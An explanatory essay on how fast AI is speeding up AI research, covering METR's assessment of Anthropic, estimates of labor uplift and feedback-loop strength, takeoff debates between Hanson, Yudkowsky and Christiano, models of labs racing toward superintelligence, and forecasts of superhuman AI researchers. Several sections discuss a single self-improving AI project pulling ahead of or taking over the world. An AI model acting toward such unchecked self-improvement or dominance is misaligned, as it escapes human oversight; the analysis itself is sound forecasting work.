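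If a lab has spare chips, a fixed waiting time for experiments is less of a problem for extra copies than for extra speed, because one group can wait for its results while others run different experiments. If chips are scarce, the extra groups have to wait too. Better judgment helps with both waiting times and chip shortages when it lets a researcher reach the same result with fewer or smaller experiments. For example, a run that needs a thousandth of the compute can use a tenth of the chips and finish in a hundredth of the time. But if an idea shows its value only at full scale, even an excellent researcher has to wait for the full run.

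## How much AI has sped up research inside AI companies

AI has sped up research at Anthropic despite scarce computing power and slow experiments. Anthropic recently gave METR, an outside evaluator, an unusually close look at its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI is the main reason.

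### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they did not try those models themselves.

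The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimates a speed-up of about 2 times relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3.

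This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying trend. The unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

When the evaluators included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure based on Anthropic's models alone could be the better guide.

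Anthropic seems to have doubled a pace that was already high. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. That earlier acceleration also shows that progress can nearly double in speed when people find better training methods, so faster progress by itself is weak evidence that AI is doing the research.

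The evaluators guess that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but think other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the increase is only from 1 to 1.4, the figure is about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, 1.3 is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for this year, so how surprising the assessment is depends heavily on which measurement is right.

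AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speed-up so far has probably come from AI helping people rather than replacing them.

Readers cannot check the guess of 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which forecasters would need to test their models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that either. Much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and even people who saw it disagree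 about what it means, or are at least unsure.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

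### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

To double the pace of overall progress, AI has to do much more than double what researchers achieve. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

Effective compute is the product of software and training compute, and researchers speed up only the software. Suppose each factor triples in a normal year, so that effective compute grows 9-fold. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, software has to improve 27-fold, which is three triplings instead of one, so software progress must be three times as fast. If software normally accounted for two thirds of overall progress, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration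 and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next step is to convert the speedup in software progress into an equivalent increase in labor. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, as Forethought did in its simulation. The pace of software progress then grows with the square root of labor, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Kwa (2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labor slightly more weight, with an exponent of 0.55, which would lower the range to 3.5 to 7.4 times.

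This calculation would fail if labor and compute were strong complements. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, extra labor could never more than double research effort, so it could not make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If the assessment is right about the acceleration and its cause, either compute has not been such a strict bottleneck at Anthropic, or AI has also helped researchers learn more from each experiment.

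Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute kept software improving at a steady rate. Now that software improves faster, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the labor uplift may need to be about 10.

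The law of research progress gives a similar answer with plausible numbers. Suppose software normally triples each year but has improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then about 2.3 times better than it would otherwise have been. If β is 0.315, Lifland's value in December, keeping up the pace takes another 30 percent more research effort, which requires 68 percent more labor. The required labor uplift therefore rises from 6.25 to 10.5. If β is 1, it rises to 32, so this step adds a lot of uncertainty.

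The estimate of overall progress matters at least as much. The table below applies the first two steps to different results from the assessment. It assumes that AI causes 80 percent of each acceleration and that software used to account for between half and two thirds of progress.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone | Speed-up of software progress | Labor uplift, before ideas get harder |
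|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.1 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| 1.9 (main measurement) | 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95 percent interval) | 2.4 | 3.2 to 3.9 | 10 to 15 |

A tenfold uplift is a reasonable inference from the main measurement once ideas have become harder to find. But if the figure for all developers is more accurate, the uplift could be only about threefold.

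### Ten times the speed is worth more than ten times the staff

Cotra compares the tenfold uplift to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside, so they do everything ten times faster. This speedup is much better than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person.

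In the law of research progress, the time warp raises serial speed, to which the parallelization exponent λ does not apply. To get the same benefit from hiring, Anthropic would need 100 times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, or more than 2,000 times as many if λ is 0.3. Cotra doubts that any number of extra people would have been enough. She would be right if Anthropic had reached the kind of ceiling on parallel work that Trammell describes.

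Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the same quantity by comparing two options. An uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI systems or with no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast.

These comparisons measure the overall uplift from AI, but even a precise measurement wouldn't show how much of it came from speed, ability or the number of copies. An agent that finishes a day's coding in ten minutes raises the uplift, and so does a model that helps a researcher avoid a useless experiment. A company could also get part of the gain by running thousands of copies at once.

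### What staff report, and what their code suggests

Anthropic staff informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to the calculated figure of 10. This is only weak support for the calculated figure, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (METR, 2026), but Kwa notes that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and METR thinks they probably save developers time now. Its later experiments provide only very weak evidence of how much time they save, partly because lower pay changed who took part, and partly because it is hard to time someone who is running several agents at once.

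People also tend to report how much faster they work, when the value of their work is what matters. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Some of the speedup is on tasks that people would never have done by hand. Kwa mentions a colleague's project in which someone redid the entire statistical analysis just to check one result.

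Anthropic's earlier surveys also had weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed one from the company's February risk report and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. In March, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold uplift, but Redwood Research thought AI was very unlikely to be as useful as making all the staff four times as fast. If staff overestimated their uplift then, they could still be overestimating it now.

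The amount of code that staff produce is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code implies an overall uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate stays close to 2.8 however well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved some of their time out of coding, so AI must have made coding far more than eight times as fast to produce the observed increase. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved time into coding, so AI must have made it less than eight times as fast.

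AI probably speeds up writing routine code more than writing important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

Kwa's estimate was for the second quarter and covered only coding agents, so it doesn't rule out an uplift of 10 in October. For the uplift to reach 10, it would have had to grow about fourfold in five months, or much of it would have to come from help with other work. The table's range of 4 to 6 is easier to reconcile with the estimate.

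### What Anthropic's automation figures measure

In August 2026, AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision. Of Anthropic's figures, this is the most direct measure of automation and the closest to the automated share in Tadepalli's model. However, it counts only the work AI did, which may be less than it could have done.

In Tadepalli's model, with σ at 0.61, automating 26 percent of tasks would raise research output only 2.2-fold, even with unlimited inference compute. A tenfold increase would require AI to do at least 59 percent of the tasks. But the model assumes that AI doesn't help people with the tasks it can't do alone. If the uplift at Anthropic really is around 10, AI must help a great deal with the work that people still lead.

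Some other figures measure automation only in coding. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Engineers still direct and review this work, and coding is only part of research, so the automated share of research could be much lower. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks is a better guide to what AI can do in coding. It reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

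Two more results are mainly about ability. Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tadepalli would count better work on the same task as a gain in efficiency, but calculating that gain would require knowing how much computing power each model used. In the second result, Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This is evidence of better research taste, which Tadepalli's model does not represent separately.

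A lab can get more code by automating more tasks, running more agents or accepting longer programs, so the eightfold increase in code doesn't measure the share of tasks automated or efficiency. None of these figures measures efficiency, which is the main source of uncertainty about whether Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion hold.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next one. In September, before METR published its assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research 9 percent more productive, less than the 15 percent needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

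This estimate comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of that period and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported at the end. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of about 4.

Besides relying on weak evidence from self-reports, the estimate is probably too high because labor is only one input to research. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a fourfold labor uplift only doubles research effort, for an average gain of 4.4 percent per point. Even Cotra's tenfold uplift gives only 7.5 percent, about half the threshold, and the true figure would be lower because AI has gained more points since Opus 4.8.

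The acceleration that METR measured provides another check, because a feedback loop can speed up progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose that each improvement made possible by extra staff and chips leads to half as much further progress through better AI, which leads to half as much again, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. More generally, if the strength of the loop is k, the model by Cunningham and colleagues implies that progress settles at

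1 / (1 − k)

times its old pace, provided that staff and computing power keep growing as before. If k reaches 1, the pace never settles, and the acceleration sustains itself.

A doubled pace therefore implies a loop strength of only 0.5, or a gain of 7.7 percent per point. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times implies gains of about 5 to 10 percent per point. So the assessment is consistent with the earlier estimate of 9 percent, and it does not show that Anthropic has reached the 15 percent threshold. It does suggest that the loop is stronger than Naam thought, since a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam estimated, would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as before.

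This calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new pace. If the loop became stronger only recently, the pace may still be rising, and the loop's true strength would be higher than 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect that strength to increase, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

However, some of the acceleration may come from a change that a company can make only once. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic made a similar shift, part of its speed-up came from running many more copies of its AI rather than from better AI. A company that already runs coding agents on 2 percent of its research compute cannot increase that share 100-fold again.

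The loop could also become self-sustaining if AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, even if its other abilities improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the result. METR's measurement covers well-specified tasks, most of which a computer can check, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR is uncertain how well the measurement reflects AI's abilities in the wider world.

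## Could many weaker systems outpace a single leading lab?

If AI keeps speeding up research at a company like Anthropic, that company could pull far ahead of its rivals. But together they probably have more staff and computing power, and they might keep up or even take the lead with somewhat weaker models. Forecasters were debating this long before AI could do research.

### One project or the whole economy

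In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both took extremely fast growth seriously, and Hanson thought past trends pointed to a world economy growing 100 to 1,000 times faster sometime in the next century. But Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve itself until it was more powerful than everyone else, while Hanson expected many projects to advance together.

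Hanson imagined a company that builds tools for improving its own tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and eventually becomes able to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. These tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson attributed this to the fact that a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

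Hanson distinguished an AI system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or swap. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards, then everyone benefits from everyone else's work and nobody gets far ahead. A single project could pull far ahead only by finding a rapid series of powerful architectural insights, and Hanson saw no sign of such a series in AI research. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it only about a million times as effective, which he considered far too little to take over the world. That arithmetic is less reassuring than it looks, because 33 doublings would make the system about 8.6 billion times as effective.

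Yudkowsky thought history was a poor guide because human brains had not changed over its course, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would be improving the thing that does the research. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which runs away once each event triggers slightly more than one further event. He also expected the gains to stay inside the project, because AIs with different designs could not easily share them. Two AIs that had each learned about the same apple would represent it differently, and a change to one AI's code would be useless in another's.

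He also objected that Hanson treated AIs as cheap humans. He argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, and that "four chimps do not equal one human", although a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's. The number of copies, their serial speed and their ability would therefore each affect progress separately, and a model that only adds workers would miss the largest effects. Hanson replied that the flaws in human brains might leave plenty of room for improvement, but that they are not evidence of how quickly anyone could find the improvements.

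Hanson's view has held up better on sharing. In 2008 researchers built nearly every AI system from scratch, and Yudkowsky could fairly point out that nobody bought ready-made knowledge for a new one. Today anyone can download a trained model and adapt it. Most leading models also use variants of one design, the transformer, so a method that works at one lab has a good chance of working at another. But Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and language models have got much further that way than he expected. In his defence, the text they learn from is a vast stock of human knowledge, the kind of content he thought AI would have to inherit.

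### Slightly weaker systems come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made a different case for gradual and widely shared progress. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so he expected somebody to build slightly weaker AI before anyone built the most powerful kind. He expected the weaker AI to have already transformed the world by then, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the stronger AI would bring. Whoever built the stronger system would therefore be competing against people with systems nearly as good.

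Suppose a leading lab's new AI makes its research ten times as fast. If no other lab has useful AI, the leader moves ten times as fast as its rivals. But if the rivals have slightly weaker AI that makes them eight times as fast, the leader moves only 1.25 times as fast as they do, although everyone is progressing far faster than before.

Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with a little over 4 percent for the sixteen-year doubling that Yudkowsky used to describe the modern economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the outcome of such a takeoff as depending less on any one actor and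 more on the usual competition between companies and governments.

Yudkowsky and Christiano continued much the same argument when they later discussed the essay directly. Christiano thinks the real disagreement is about the period before powerful AI arrives, and whether something makes weaker systems far less useful than stronger ones. Chimpanzees are the natural example for Yudkowsky's side, since they share about 95 percent of our DNA but can understand far less than 95 percent of what we can. If AI research has a threshold of this kind, a lab just below it might benefit very little from being close.

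The record so far fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research while it still needed people for the most important parts. There was no long period in which AI was useless for research, followed by a sudden jump. But the record doesn't cover systems much better than human researchers, where Yudkowsky expected the largest effects.

### How much computing power makes up for a weaker model?

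An equation from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes it possible to put numbers on the contest. Gan, an economist, models several labs racing from Automated Coder to TED-AI, two of the AI Futures Project's milestones. Each lab progresses at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x·K)^ε

F is the capability of the lab's models, from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. K is the lab's total compute, and x is the share it uses for capabilities research. Research productivity, φ, rises with F because better models do better research. Gan sets the exponent ε at 0.5, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research.

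Suppose rivals pool their computing power to compete with a single leader. If their models are half as productive, they need to double the second factor to keep up, which takes four times the leader's research compute. If their models are a tenth as productive, they need a hundred times as much. In general, rivals whose productivity is a fraction q of the leader's need (1/q)^(1/ε) times the compute.

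A tenfold difference is quite possible in this model, because Gan assumes that productivity rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and TED-AI milestones. Rivals still at Automated Coder when the leader reached TED-AI would need a hundred times the leader's compute just to stop the gap from growing.

The result depends heavily on the exponent, which Gan assumed rather than estimated:

| Exponent (ε) | Compute needed at half the productivity | Compute needed at a tenth of the productivity | Leader's share of all research compute at which half-as-productive rivals match it |
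|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | about 2,150 times | 9% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 20% |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 27% |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 33% |

A low exponent favours the leader because extra chips are then a poor substitute for a better model. At an exponent of 0.5, the half-as-productive rivals could match the leader only if they pooled their compute and the leader held no more than a fifth of all research compute.

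The actual division of research compute among the labs is mostly secret, a problem Whitfill and Wu also faced. In Gan's main example, three labs have equal amounts, so any two of them together have twice as much as the third. At an exponent of 0.5, those two could together match the third if their models were at least 71 percent as productive as the third lab's.

A lab that has fallen behind could also shift computing power from its customers to research, but this would not help much. Raising the research share from 50 to 95 percent speeds up progress by only 38 percent at a given level of capability. In Gan's example, it shortens the whole takeoff from 18 to 14.6 months.

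All of this assumes that enough computing power can always compensate for a weaker AI. If the leader's AI can find improvements that the rivals' AI would never find, as in the apple-picking model, no amount of computing power will make up for that until the rivals get a better AI.

### A lead of five weeks

Near the end of a takeoff, being half as productive could mean lagging by only a very short time. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months and going from Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of those months, and the second half takes only 3.

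Applying the same equation to a rival that has as much compute as the leader, but reaches Automated Coder later and copies nothing, gives these results:

| Rival reaches Automated Coder | Leader's advantage in productivity when it reaches TED-AI | Compute the rival would need to match the leader's pace at that point | Rival reaches TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months late | 1.9 times | 3.7 times the leader's | 5 weeks late |
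| 6 months late | 3.0 times | 9.2 times the leader's | 10 weeks late |

The rival does the same research as the leader but later, when it has more chips, so its lag shrinks from three months to five weeks. The gap in ability still grows over that period. The leader's models are about 10 percent more productive than the rival's when the rival starts its takeoff, and almost twice as productive by the time the leader finishes.

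Hanson and Yudkowsky could both find support in this race. The second lab is never more than three months behind, as Hanson would expect in a field where competitors have similar resources. But a five-week lead could matter a great deal, because if the leader kept up its final speed, it would cover another 39 percent of the distance from Automated Coder to TED-AI in that time. Whether that is enough for a decisive advantage depends on what AI beyond TED-AI can do, which Gan's model does not cover.

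### Duplicated work, secrets and different ideas

The differences between separate labs and one large lab could change the answer by a factor of four. Suppose four rivals each have as much compute as the leader but are half as productive, and the exponent is 0.5. Working alone, each progresses at half the leader's pace. If they keep all their results secret, adding more such labs makes no difference, because the fastest of them is still half as fast as the leader.

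If the four merge into one organisation with four times the compute of each, they match the leader's pace. If they stay separate but share every result immediately and never duplicate work, their combined pace is twice the leader's. The merged organisation is slower than this ideal because the exponent includes the losses from doing more research at once.

Real companies fall somewhere between these cases. They have different staff, models and research traditions, so they may explore ideas that one large lab would neglect. If the ceiling Trammell describes on parallel work comes from coordination within each organisation, several labs could also make use of more chips than one lab could. But companies that hide their results can't tell when they are repeating each other's failures. Much of their research also has the same aims, such as better scores on the same benchmarks, so it probably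 overlaps a good deal.

Gan considers a world in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so all of them work from the same frontier and no lab can get ahead. But Gan measures the shared effort by the labs' average contribution instead of their total, so three labs that share everything progress no faster than one. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how much pooling would speed up research.

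It does suggest that sharing could slow research down. If no lab can win a lead, none has a competitive reason to hurry, and each bears the full danger that its own research adds. In the main example, research falls from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, and the takeoff stretches from 18 to 69 months. These figures depend on Gan's assumption of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and on every lab caring about that risk and publishing its research. An open group that faced a secretive leader would still have a reason to race, and would be giving that leader its ideas.

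### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a rough guide to what groups outside the leading lab can use. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

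The gaps between the leading lab and its followers are surprisingly small, partly because followers can use published research and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Copying takes much less effort than inventing, as the NanoGPT speedrun showed, so followers can stay close with far fewer resources, but a lab that only copies can't overtake the leader.

The comparison with public models also makes followers look closer than they are, because a lab can use its best model for research before selling access to it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a model significantly more capable than its best public one. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than those they had released. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a follower three months behind the public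 version is seven months behind the company's internal models.

That hidden part of the lead may grow. Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Rivals couldn't distill those models without access to their outputs. A rival could still steal the weights, which would immediately give it the leader's productivity, but it would need as many chips as the leader to match its pace.

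Measuring the gap in months can also hide changes in how much progress separates the leader from its followers. If the leader now progresses twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a follower that stays six months behind is behind by twice as much progress as it used to be.

### Superintelligence as a collective

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, doubt that superintelligence will be a single mind. They argue that the great advances in intelligence have been social. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions handle problems that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next advance to come from billions of people working with hundreds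 of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

Their evidence from AI concerns what happens inside one model. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason step by step, produce something like a debate when they work on hard problems, with different perspectives that question and correct each other. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate. Developers hadn't trained the models to do this, and the pattern became more common when base models were rewarded only for correct answers.

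This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but weak evidence that many labs will outpace one. If a single model can contain a useful debate, its owner gets the benefit without any partners. The history is also weak evidence for many labs. Groups of chimpanzees, however large, did not develop writing, so individual brains had to reach some level of ability before social organisation could add so much. Today's models, trained on the products of human culture, may well have passed that level, but a stronger model could still gain more from organisation than a weaker one.

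*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a blog post written in reply, objects that groups can also make their members stupider. It cites falling returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well, and suggests that intelligence and stupidity might now roughly cancel out, so that neither people nor AI agents can get much further. AI's recent results in mathematics are evidence against such a limit. The post's warning about analogies is more useful. Developers can design AI agents in ways that human societies never allowed, so human history may overstate or understate what groups of agents can do.

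In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat collectives as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new kinds of algorithm and recursive self-improvement. They also set a different bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. A single system can meet this standard by running millions of instances. They think it is hard to deny that billions of instances would amount to superintelligence if each had only a typical person's ability but ran much faster than a person.

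A collective could improve itself even if its members stayed the same. Specialists do their work with fewer resources, and the group can use what it saves to add members and create new specialities. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. The gains from specialization could compound, unlike those from a one-time increase in the number of agents.

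It is unclear how important specialization will be. Most of today's AI "specialists" are one general model given different instructions, so groups of them gain mainly from working in parallel. Human groups also gain from real differences in what their members know, and whether copies of one model can do the same is an open question. If they can't, weaker systems from separate labs have an advantage, because those labs train different models. But a leading lab could also train its own specialists.

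Having many agents therefore doesn't require having many labs. Genewein and colleagues describe two kinds of collective. One resembles a market, in which many owners' agents trade services and no participant understands the whole. In the other, a central planner directs millions of near-identical agents. Human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, but an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee. A market of agents would fit Hanson's picture. A centrally directed collective could belong to one company, and would give Yudkowsky's single project the benefits of having many agents too.

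### What would decide the race

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky agreed with the list. Leaks and shared standards narrow the gap. The gap widens when each win makes the next one easier, when competitors start with very different resources, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones.

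Evidence on the last condition is mixed. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes, which favors a large community of followers. But a small group of contributors produced most of the NanoGPT speedrun's gains, so a few people with good judgment can matter a great deal even where progress comes in small steps. One of the studies led by Gundlach also found that better algorithms depend on large training runs. If that continues, a small lab can copy the leader's method and gain little from it.

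Teams with weaker systems have the best chance of outpacing a leading lab if they can obtain models nearly as good as the leader's, hold most of the research compute between them, and work on improvements that separate teams can find and share. The leader is more likely to stay ahead if it can keep its strongest model to itself and extra compute does little to make up for weaker models. Both sets of conditions partly hold today. Followers are only months behind on public measures, but the strongest models are private, and the labs that own them have strong reasons to keep their methods secret.

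How long a leader must keep its secrets depends on the speed of the takeoff. Yudkowsky thought his argument would hold even if takeoff took two years, and Hanson answered that the rest of the world might notice after one year and destroy the AI. Yudkowsky considered two years of secrecy difficult but hardly unheard of. In Gan's example, a few months of secrecy would be enough. If rivals received each of the leader's advances exactly six months late, they would have only its models from month 12 when the leader reached TED-AI. Those models would be about a fifth as productive, and the rivals would need 26 times the leader's research compute to match its pace.

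## How forecast dates for superintelligence move with the tradeoff

A forecast date for superintelligence combines two estimates: when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, and how long superintelligence will take after that. People often merge the two. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), for example, describes a company that uses a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to build better AI and quickly ends up with superintelligence. This happens only if the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong, which depends on how much extra copies, speed and ability help.

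### The forecast of November 10, 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress on the team, gave SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

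The main reason for the update was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters estimated that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, they then modelled the rough trend of the *AI 2027* scenario and found that the scenario reached the same speed-up in about April 2027. If the estimate is right, AI's effect on research is about five months ahead of the scenario.

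This finding is surprising because AI had been advancing more slowly than the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would have put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. The surprising finding and the slower progress could both be correct if a given level of AI ability helps researchers more than the scenario assumed.

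The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues, however, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a SAR with human intentions. If companies or governments did slow down, SAR could arrive much later than 2027, and that delay would not show that the forecast was wrong about the technology.

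### Simple trends and a filtered model

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
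| Uplift per point of ability | Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The full model is right, but only in simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the simple methods extend one trend and leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring. The method based on uplift per point gives an earlier date if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened within a year, making the trend steeper.

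With the simple methods, the date also depends on whether a forecaster looks at labor or ability. Extending the trend in research taste gives a date about a year earlier than extending the trend in labor uplift. Staff may exaggerate their uplift, which would make the true date later still, but Lifland and colleagues also think an exponential trend may be too cautious.

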